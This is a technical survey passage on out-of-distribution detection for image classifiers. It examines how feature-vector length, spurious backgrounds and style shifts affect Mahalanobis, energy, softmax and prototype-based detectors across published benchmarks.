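The cloth activates one feature, so its feature vector is short and its largest logit is low. The cattle dog activates four, as many as the Dalmatian, so neither score separates it from the known breeds. Its combination of upright ears and spots is new, but the network learned each of those features from a different breed. A distance score could still detect the cattle dog if shepherds rarely activate the "spots" feature.

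### Overlapping lengths

*DAVIS* (2026) states as a general observation that activation statistics are consistently larger for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs, meaning that their averages differ. But two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily. If the feature norms in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the AUROC of the norm score is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$. This is 98% for $\Delta = 3$ but only 64% for $\Delta = 0.5$.

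In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein report that OOD images can even have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images in off-the-shelf pretrained networks. They note that the evidence for shorter OOD vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

Feature vector length also varies for reasons unrelated to class. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* cites face recognition findings that length reflects image quality. A poor photograph of a known class may therefore have a shorter vector than a sharp photograph of a novel class.

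### How length distorts Mahalanobis distance

Under the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance, nearly all high-dimensional vectors of a class have lengths close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\|\mu_c\|^2}$. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the lengths average about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's 1,024-dimensional training features and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. The spread around the class means also differed between classes. A class's variance in a given direction differed from the shared variance by about 50% on average (the square root of their deviation score, 0.26).

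A small example shows how this can make a detector miss a novel image. Class A has mean (2, 0, 0) and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and class B has mean (0, 10, 0) and standard deviation 5. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is $(1+25)/2=13$. The table gives the squared distance to the nearest class mean. For the last column, the features and class means are scaled to length 1, and the distances are not divided by a variance.

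| Image | Feature | Shared variance | Each class's own variance | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class B | (5, 10, 0) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Novel | (0, 0, 2) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

With the shared variance, the novel image looks more familiar than the known one, even though its feature vector is at right angles to both class means. The vector is short, so it lies close to the short mean of class A, and the wide spread of class B increases the shared variance, which shrinks the scaled distance further. Dividing every feature vector by its length makes the known image look more familiar than the novel one.

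The same problem explains some failures on very simple images. A black or single-colour image activates few features and so produces a short feature vector. Müller and Hein tested 17 types of synthetic image and counted a failure when a detector accepted more than 10% of the images of one type. Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 types with SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP-pretrained transformer. It failed on none when they scaled the feature vectors to length 1.

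### Gains from dividing by the length

Mahalanobis++ also estimates the class means and covariance from features scaled to length 1. For SwinV2-B, this lowered the deviation score from 0.26 to 0.12. The ImageNet images that the detector wrongly rejected were also spread more evenly across classes, coming from 728 classes instead of 634.

Scaling reduced FPR@95 on NINCO for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks, and the average over all 44 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. The three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular augmentation and regularisation recipe. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in such networks already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so scaling has less to correct.

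They report separate SSB-Hard results for three networks. The table shows the FPR@95 before and after scaling, with the energy score for comparison.

| Network | NINCO | SSB-Hard | Energy score, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3 → 22.4 | 53.8 → 46.9 | 47.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 → 31.3 | 81.4 → 62.0 | 47.8 |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5 → 38.8 | 72.8 → 62.8 | 65.2 |

Scaling helps on both near sets, but the detector still accepts about half or more of the SSB-Hard images. On SwinV2-B, the energy score accepts 14 percentage points fewer of them. The energy score depends on feature length through the logits, so length may contain useful information for this model, although the two scores differ in other ways.

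The gains were larger on two tests where plain Mahalanobis distance had done little better than chance, or worse. In Kim and Yoon's results, scaling raised its AUROC by 19 points on SSB-Hard with ResNet-50, and by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100. Variation in feature length was therefore a major cause of both failures. Even with scaling, the detector scored below the softmax baseline.

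Scaling may correct some of the same errors as relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second distance that also tends to grow with feature length. In Müller and Hein's NINCO results, the relative version had an average FPR@95 of 49.2%, 4.6 points lower than the plain version. After scaling, the two were almost equal, at 43.2% and 42.9%.

### Radial scaling

Instead of removing all differences in length, Janiak and colleagues adjust them with an exponent $\beta$:

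$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta},\qquad \|\phi_\beta(z)\|=\|z\|^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector. Its direction stays the same, and $\beta$ controls how much of the difference in length remains. For vectors of length 4 and 16:

| $\beta$ | New lengths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 and 256 | Larger relative difference |
| 0 | 4 and 16 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | Smaller relative difference |
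| 1 | 1 and 1 | No difference |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.06 | Reversed order |

Janiak and colleagues describe values above 1 as a strong contraction, but under the formula these values also turn the longest vectors into the shortest.

The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and novel datasets. To choose it without OOD data, they use held-out ImageNet training images:

1. They try values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and rescale the features with each.
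2. For each value, they estimate $m$, the number of directions in which features vary locally, from the distances to each feature's 50 nearest neighbours.
3. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, in descending order, and take the size of its slope, $|s|$.
4. They compute $P(\beta)=m|s|$ and average its values at the two ends of the range. They then choose the $\beta$ between the ends whose $P$ differs most from this average. If no value stands out, they choose the $\beta$ with the largest $P$.

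The rule is hard to justify from their other findings. Across networks, a smaller $m|s|$ was associated with better detection, yet within a network the rule usually picks the $\beta$ that makes $m|s|$ largest. They point out that a pattern across networks need not hold within one. The chosen $\beta$ also depends on the range of values tried, because the end points of that range set the reference level.

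The gains on NINCO are small. The table gives the average FPR@95 over 21 transformers.

| Distance | Original length | Length 1 | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 46.5 | 45.0 | 44.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 42.8 | 42.1 | 41.8 |

For plain Mahalanobis distance, the chosen $\beta$ did better than length 1 on 11 networks, tied on 3 and did worse on 7. Janiak and colleagues don't report SSB-Hard separately for scaled features, so whether the method helps there is unclear.

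Scaling features to length 1 gained only 1.5 points in Janiak and colleagues' study, compared with 10.9 in Müller and Hein's. The choice of networks explains part of the difference, since Müller and Hein also tested convolutional networks and Swin transformers. The test procedures probably differed too, because the results differ for what appears to be the same large EVA-02 transformer. Müller and Hein report 90.1% classification accuracy and an improvement from 22.2% to 18.6% on NINCO, while Janiak and colleagues report 84.8% accuracy and a deterioration from 35.6% to 38.8%.

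### Why length can both help and harm

The norm score correctly flags a blank image with a short feature vector as out-of-distribution (OOD), but Mahalanobis distance misses it. Feature length can therefore help detect far-OOD inputs as a separate signal, yet still cause errors when it affects a distance score that doesn't control for it.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a similar effect with a detector that uses a neural network to estimate how common a feature vector is among known images. Scaling the vectors to length 1 strongly improved its far-OOD detection. It also made the estimates correlate with the vectors' original lengths, which they had not done before. A vector's direction can therefore contain some of the same information as its length.

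Feature length is a less dependable signal for near-OOD inputs, but its variation between known images still distorts distances. Normalizing feature vectors to remove these length differences can therefore improve near-OOD detection even when novel and known vectors are equally long on average. In some networks, normalizing can also discard useful information, as in the ResNet-50 on which a length threshold improved NCI.

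## Shared backgrounds and other spurious features

A detector can also accept a novel object because of its surroundings. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a network may use the water to recognise them. It can then map a photograph of a boat on a lake to a feature close to the waterbird mean, even though a boat doesn't look like a bird.

### A boat on water

Suppose a feature has two coordinates. The object coordinate is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for anything else. The background coordinate is 3 for water, −3 for land and 0 for a plain studio. If every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, the class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3).

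| Image | Feature | Squared distance to waterbird mean | Squared distance to landbird mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | (0, 3) | 1 | 37 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −3) | 36 | 4 |
| Boat in a studio | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |

The detector rates the boat on water as more familiar than the waterbird on land, and the class mean nearest to the bird is the wrong one. The boat in the studio is easier to detect because it shares neither an object nor a background with the training images.

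Scores based on the classifier's outputs can fail in the same way. Suppose a linear classifier weights the two coordinates in proportion to the class means, with positive outputs favouring "waterbird". Its output is $0+3\cdot3=9$ for the boat on water and $1-9=-8$ for the waterbird on land, so it is confident about both images and slightly more so about the boat.

Real training sets contain exceptions, which can reduce the weight that Mahalanobis distance gives to the background. If some waterbirds are on land, the background varies within the class, so the distance divides differences in background by a larger variance. The next table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean, assuming equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and a variance of 0.25 in the object coordinate.

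| Birds on their usual background | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Boat on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.1 |

At 50% and 70%, the boat has the largest distance, as it should. At 90%, the waterbird on land has a larger distance than the boat. A threshold that accepts 95% of the birds must accept some of those in unusual places, so it also accepts the boat. If all the images scored exactly as in the table, the FPR@95 for boats on water would be 100%, but the AUROC would still be 90%, because nine in ten birds have a smaller distance than the boat.

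### Spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) introduced this problem to OOD detection in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They model an image as $x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$. The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, define the class. The environmental features $z_e$, such as the background, can be spurious. A spurious OOD input, like the boat on water, has a novel object in a familiar environment. If the environment is also unfamiliar, as with a cat indoors, the OOD input is non-spurious.

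They tested both types on three two-class tasks:

- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with separate landscapes, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The spurious OOD inputs are landscapes without a bird.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the classifier has to tell grey hair from other hair. Most of the grey-haired people are men, and the spurious OOD inputs are bald men.
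- ColorMNIST shows the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on four background colours, two of which usually go with each digit. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours.

The non-spurious inputs came from unrelated datasets, such as house numbers and indoor scenes. Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 four times at each correlation level and used the energy score as the detector. The table gives the average FPR@95. Its second column shows the share of training images with the usual background or, for CelebA, the usual gender.

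| Training data | Usual pairing | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 50% | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 70% | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| ColorMNIST | 90% | 30.5 | 7.7 |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 59.9 | 19.2 |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74.4 | 51.3 |
| CelebA | 70% | 70.2 | 12.1 |
| CelebA | about 80% | 71.3 | 13.9 |

The coloured digits give the clearest evidence that a stronger correlation worsens detection of spurious OOD inputs. On Waterbirds, the FPR@95 rises by 14 points between 50% and 70% and then levels off, but the standard deviation between runs is about 12 points. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) also reports that Waterbirds results depend on the random seed used to generate the images. The one-point rise on CelebA is well within the variation between runs.

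Correlation between the background and the type of bird can't be the only cause. At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird, yet the detector accepts 60% of the empty landscapes and only 19% of the non-spurious images. An empty landscape resembles a training image with the bird removed, whether or not the background predicts the class.

The correlation also harms detection of images with unfamiliar backgrounds. On Waterbirds, FPR@95 for these non-spurious images rises by 32 points, more than it does for spurious ones. A network that can rely on the background may learn less about the birds, which would leave the detector with fewer useful features.

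The classifier's predictions confirm that it uses the background. Ming and colleagues found that it labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. On CelebA, it labelled 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair.

### Feature scores compared with output scores

Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors at one level of correlation per dataset: 90% for ColorMNIST, 70% for Waterbirds and about 80% for CelebA. One detector, the Gram score, checks whether features at many layers occur together as they do in training images. Each cell gives the FPR@95 for spurious inputs, then for non-spurious inputs.

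| Detector | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
| ODIN | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 15.0 / 0.0 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram | 4.3 / 0.1 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

Mahalanobis distance and the Gram score detect nearly all the non-spurious inputs. On spurious inputs, they do much better than the output scores only on the coloured digits. On CelebA, the energy score beats both.

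This version of Mahalanobis distance combines features from all the layers. Zhang and Ranganath used only features from the penultimate layer and trained networks at spurious correlations of 50%, 70% and 90%. As the correlation rose, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability and other output scores on spurious inputs fell, sometimes to chance or below. Mahalanobis distance changed less with the correlation but performed poorly throughout. On Waterbirds, it could be worse than the output scores even when the correlation was strong.

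Zhang and Ranganath suggest that output scores and feature scores fail for different reasons. An output score fails when the prediction depends mainly on the background, which becomes more likely as the correlation rises. A feature score fails when the features contain information about the background, whether or not the classifier relies on it. A familiar background makes a novel input look normal in the feature directions that encode the background, so only the other directions can reveal that the input is novel. Ren and colleagues found the same kind of dilution with Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100.

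### A theorem about confident errors

Ming and colleagues prove that a classifier can be highly confident about an input that has no class-defining features. Their model has two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and several environments:

- The invariant features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ in every environment.
- The environmental features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment.
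- The vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, and there are no more environments than environmental features.

Under these assumptions, some direction $p$ has the same ratio $\beta=p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. A classifier can then use $p^\top z_e$ as a shortcut with the same optimal weight in each one. Training for a classifier that is optimal in every environment may therefore still find one that uses the background.

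Now take a novel input whose object features are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so that they favour neither class. The classifier assigns it the probability

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\beta\,p^\top z_e-\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\big)},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of training images with $y=1$. If the classes are equally large and $\beta=1$, a background value of $p^\top z_e=2.3$ gives a probability of 99%. A suitable background can produce any probability between 0 and 1.

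The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. When a known object appears on the same background, its invariant features contribute an average of $2\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|^2/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ in favour of the right class. If this contribution is large compared with the effect of the background, the classifier will still be less certain about most novel inputs than about known ones. The theorem concerns the classifier's probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to distance scores.

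### Training for robustness to the background

Ming and colleagues tried five training methods that discourage a classifier from relying on the environment. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest loss across combinations of class and environment, did best. It lowered the energy score's FPR@95 on spurious inputs from 74.2% to 70.8% on Waterbirds and from 71.3% to 68.8% on CelebA. Both reductions are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

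Zhang and Ranganath propose a more direct remedy, which first breaks the correlation in the training data by weighting each image by

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)},$$

where $y$ is the class and $z$ the background. If the two types of bird are equally common and 90% are on their usual background, a waterbird on water gets a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and a waterbird on land gets $0.5/0.1=5$. The two backgrounds then have equal total weight within each class.

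In the two-coordinate example, a classifier that uses only the object gives the boat a probability of 50% for each class, so an output score can detect it. A distance score may still fail, because the features can contain the background even if the classifier does not use it. For feature scores, Zhang and Ranganath therefore penalize the mutual information between the background and the pair of features and class. This penalizes features that contain information about the background, both overall and within each class.

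The penalty has to use the weighted data. If nearly all waterbirds in the original data are on water, features that predict the type of bird also predict the background, so removing all information about the background would remove most of the information about the type of bird.

Zhang and Ranganath report that this training substantially improves both output and feature scores, even where methods like those Ming and colleagues tested don't work. However, the Waterbirds results at 50% suggest that breaking the correlation is not enough, since the energy score still accepted 60% of the spurious inputs when there was no correlation. The penalty could also help by removing background information that remains in the features without any correlation.

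The method also requires someone to know which property is spurious. If the images have no background labels, Zhang and Ranganath suggest using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background, which works only if the object is near the centre. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) argues that robustness to spurious correlations in classification always requires additional knowledge. Its own method creates images that keep the spurious features but lose the object's meaning, so the designer still has to know what to destroy.

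### SPROD

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector, SPROD, that needs no background labels and no retraining. It uses classification errors to find training images with unusual backgrounds:

1. Scale each training feature to length 1 and compute the mean of each class.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest class mean. Within each class, compute one average for the correctly classified images and a separate average for the images mistaken for each other class.
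3. Reassign each image to the nearest average within its own class, then recompute the averages. These are the prototypes.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

Suppose 90% of the birds in the two-coordinate example are on their usual background. The class means are then (1, 2.4) and (−1, −2.4). Step 2 finds that the waterbirds on land are closer to the landbird mean, so they get their own prototype at (1, −3). The table shows the squared distance to the nearest mean or prototype, without the scaling to length 1.

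| Image | One mean per class | SPROD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.36 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 4.36 | 0 |
| Boat on water | 1.36 | 1 |

SPROD corrects the order by making the waterbird on land look familiar. The boat's distance also falls slightly, so the boat looks no less familiar than before.

An extra prototype also has a drawback, because novel images near (1, −3) now look familiar too. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) prove that if a refined score no longer ranks one input above another as the original score did, the refinement lowers AUROC for some pair of known and novel distributions. The proof uses distributions that contain only those two inputs, so it doesn't show that losses are likely in practice.

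### Results on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD and 11 other detectors on five datasets, including Waterbirds and a version of CelebA that separates blond from other hair. In UrbanCars, city cars usually appear with a city background and a city object, and country cars with country ones. Only 10 of the 3,996 country cars appear with both a city background and a city object. The spurious OOD inputs show a background and an object but no car.

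Animals MetaCoCo contains photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. Each test holds out two of the animals as novel classes. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs that ImageNet networks tend to assign to a class even though they show no object from it, such as a bird feeder labeled "hummingbird" with no hummingbird in the picture. This test uses 100 ImageNet classes as the known data.

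The next table gives AUROCs for spurious inputs, using a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning.

| Detector | Waterbirds (2 classes) | CelebA (2) | UrbanCars (2) | Animals (24) | Spurious ImageNet (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 |
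| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

SPROD averages 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for nearest neighbours, the next best detector. It also has the highest average over ten networks. Its advantage comes mainly from consistency. It beats the second-best detector by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on Waterbirds, Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, but that detector is different on each dataset.

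SPROD has a larger lead on CelebA but still accepts 93.7% of the bald men. This test is also a questionable measure of novelty, because "not blond" is arguably a correct label for a bald man.

The refinement matters most when the correlation is strong. On Waterbirds, plain class means did nearly as well as the full method at 50% correlation but fell further behind at 90%. Zohrabi and colleagues also replaced the error-based groups with the same number of prototypes from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The k-means version did slightly worse on the three two-class datasets and about equally well on the others, so part of the gain comes from using several prototypes per class.

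### Fine-tuning and the choice of score

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature scores. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' transformers detected novel CIFAR classes better after fine-tuning. The number of classes may explain the difference, because a model needs only one distinction to separate two types of bird, and it can base that distinction on the background.

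SPROD's main results therefore come from favourable conditions. The network learned its features from ImageNet, not from the biased bird or car images, so the bias affects only the class means, which SPROD can correct. SPROD can't restore a distinction that training has removed from the features.

These pretrained features also complicate comparisons with robustness training. On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues list a published AUROC of 80.6% for BackMix, which trains a network on objects with swapped backgrounds, and 98.3% for SPROD with a pretrained ResNet-18. But plain nearest neighbours reached 93.9% with the same ResNet-18, so most of SPROD's lead over BackMix may come from the features.

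In another test, Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's features and prototypes but turned the distances into softmax probabilities. This lowered AUROC, most on the two-class datasets. As with logits, the softmax depends only on the differences between the distances, so an image at distances of 50 and 80 from two prototypes gets a high probability for the nearer one, although it is far from both.

This helps explain why output scores do so badly on the two-class datasets. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits, and relative Mahalanobis distance depends on only one combination of features. Both scores are weak on UrbanCars even without shared backgrounds, with AUROCs of 52.6% and 48.9% on non-spurious inputs. Plain Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reach 100.0% on the same images, though some of these images are resized scenes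 of the kind that Zhang and colleagues rejected for their artefacts.

With more classes, feature scores lose this advantage. Mahalanobis distance scores 17 points below the softmax baseline on Animals MetaCoCo and 25 points below it on Spurious ImageNet. Nearest neighbours ties with the baseline on Animals MetaCoCo and trails it by 6 points on Spurious ImageNet.

Animals MetaCoCo is also the only one of the five datasets whose novel inputs come from classes similar to the training classes. The other four use scenes, stray objects or bald men. SPROD accepts 70% of its novel animals. A held-out wolf on snow shares its background with many training images, but it also looks like a dog, so it is unclear from this result how many of the errors the background causes.

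## Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

A change of style can make a detector reject a known class because the picture is blurred, badly lit or drawn by hand. For example, the features of a pencil drawing of a dog may lie further from the class mean for dogs than those of a wolf photograph. A shared background can cause the opposite error by making a novel object look familiar.

### How a change of style moves features

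If the training set shows dogs only in photographs, training pulls the features of those photographs together but doesn't constrain the features of drawings. Suppose a feature has one coordinate for the object and one for the style. Dog photographs average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the object coordinate and only 0.5 in the style coordinate, because photographs are similar in style. The table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance to the dog mean. In the last column, the training images have the same mean but more varied styles, with a standard deviation of 2 in the style coordinate.

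| Image | Feature | Trained on photographs | Trained on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf photograph | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Dog drawing | (0, 3) | 36 | 2.25 |
| Wolf drawing | (2, 3) | 40 | 6.25 |

When the training set contains only photographs, the dog drawing looks far less familiar than the wolf photograph. Style varies little across the training set, and the distance calculation magnifies the drawing's change of style by dividing it by that small variance.

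Wolves are also harder to tell from dogs when both are drawn. If features are normally distributed around the values in the table, with the same spread as in the original photographs, Mahalanobis distance separates wolf photographs from dog photographs with an AUROC of 82%, but wolf drawings from dog drawings with an AUROC of 59%. Small differences in style between drawings change the distance more than the difference between a wolf and a dog does.

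In real networks, a shift within known classes can move features in several directions. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained three two-class networks to predict gender from faces, sentiment from book reviews and gender from hand X-rays. They then gradually changed the age of the faces, the date of the reviews and the brightness of the X-rays.

| Training data | Test data | Movement of the features | Scores that detected it |
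|---|---|---|---|
| Faces aged 26 | Younger faces | Into the space between the classes | Softmax baseline |
| Reviews from 2005 | Reviews up to 2014 | Away from both classes and their boundary | Mahalanobis distance |
| X-rays of normal brightness | Darker and brighter X-rays | Towards the boundary and outwards | Both |

On the reviews, the softmax baseline had an AUROC below 50%, because the network became more confident as the reviews became more recent. Output scores and distance scores can therefore raise false alarms on different inputs. The plots of the movements show only two directions of the feature space, so they may miss movements in other directions. The face test also changes more than style, since gender is harder to recognise in small children.

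### Full-spectrum evaluation

Ordinary OOD tests contain few or no images of known classes in a new style, so a detector loses little by flagging every image in an unusual style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed adding such images of known classes to the test and counting them as in-distribution. A detector then has to reject new classes and accept known classes whose appearance has changed.

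In one test, a small network learned to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. Digits from postal mail and house numbers from SVHN supplied the known classes in new styles. SVHN is far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but its images contain the same classes that the digit classifier was trained on. The near-OOD data included notMNIST, a set of letters that look much like MNIST images.

Without the new digit styles, four standard detectors all had an AUROC of at least 88% on the letters. With them, the softmax baseline fell to 32.5%, ODIN to 29.0% and the energy score to 25.5%, so all three usually rated a known digit as less familiar than a letter. Mahalanobis distance fell less, to 79.1%.

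The ordinary test did not require the detectors to tell letters from digits. The means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs mostly reflect style, and a score based only on them detected the letters with an AUROC of 99.8%.

The full-spectrum version is a severe test, however, because house numbers make up 57% of its known images, and a small network trained only on MNIST probably misclassifies many of them.

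Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to ImageNet. They added three sets of known classes to the usual test images:

- ImageNet-C contains images with blur, noise, fog and other artificial corruptions. They used 10,000 of them, spread over 15 types and five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, which differ from the originals mainly in how people selected them.

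The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The next table shows the drop for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The ordinary results come from Zhang and colleagues, and the full-spectrum results are averages of figures in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

| Detector | Near, ordinary | Near, full-spectrum | Far, ordinary | Far, full-spectrum |
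|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.3 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 66.1 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 50.5 | 90.9 | 64.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61.9 | 52.6 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.6 | 58.6 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.6 | 49.3 | 93.2 | 71.8 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 51.2 | 91.3 | 73.2 |

Output scores and feature scores both fall to around chance on the near sets. Plain Mahalanobis distance drops the least, but it also performed worst to begin with. On the far sets, all four feature scores do better than the two output scores. Most of that lead comes from Textures, where ViM still reaches 82.5%.

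The size of these drops depends on how many restyled images the test contains. If a share $w$ of the known images is ordinary, then

$$\text{full-spectrum AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{restyled}} .$$

For the thousand-class version, Zhang and colleagues' softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near sets, about half the fall in the table. Only 53% of the known images in that version are restyled, compared with about 79% in ImageNet-200, whose 200 classes include all of ImageNet-R. Solving for $A_{\text{restyled}}$ gives about 47% in both cases, so the softmax baseline scores restyled known images and near-OOD images as about equally familiar. The fall is larger on ImageNet-200 because more of its known images are restyled.

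Classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% in the thousand-class version. By the same calculation, the ResNet-50 classified only about 35% of the restyled images correctly. Full-spectrum evaluation therefore counts many rejections as errors even though the classifier would have misclassified those images.

### ImageNet-OOD

Full-spectrum evaluation adds new styles to the known classes. A complementary test removes new styles from the novel classes, so that a detector can succeed only by responding to the change of class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a set from the larger ImageNet database, whose photographs come from the same collection process as the training images. They chose the novel classes as follows:

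1. They removed the 1,000 training classes and every class above or below them in the class tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, contains pictures of ice cream, which is a training class.
2. They removed all organisms, because the tree handles them inconsistently. It doesn't place cattle under "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that could count as new examples of a broader known category. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and then a cat is arguably a known animal in an unfamiliar form.
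4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the training classes by eye, which excluded pairs such as violin and viola. A further six-hour review removed mislabelled images.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Step 2 makes it unsuitable for testing detectors on the novel species and breeds that are among the hardest near-OOD classes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows the average AUROC for six of the detectors. OpenImage-O comes from a different image collection, so its pictures may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as class. In the last column, the known images come from ImageNet-R and the novel images from ImageNet-OOD.

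| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |

The newer scores lose nearly all their advantage over the softmax baseline on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to zero, and none of the nine detectors beats the baseline by a full point. ViM tends to reject images that look like textures, and OpenImage-O has more of them, which explains part of ViM's lead on that dataset. But the two datasets also contain different novel classes, so style may not explain the whole change. Results could also differ for transformers, since several feature scores beat the baseline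 on them in Kim and Yoon's SSB-Hard tests.

The maximum logit has a small lead because it gives misclassified known images higher familiarity scores than the baseline does, not because it recognises novel classes better. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared novel images with only the correctly classified known images, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 86.9% against 86.3%.

The last column of the table compares style with class most directly. All six detectors usually rate a known object in a new style as less familiar than a new object in the usual style, and the softmax baseline does so least often. This could mean that a drawing differs more from a photograph than one object differs from another. To check, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image. They divided ImageNet-R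 and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC.

At equal distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (which caps large feature values) still flagged ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-OOD. For the energy score, the lines start at about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD. The softmax baseline showed no significant difference. The comparison depends on how well the separate network measures distance, and it may give too little weight to style.

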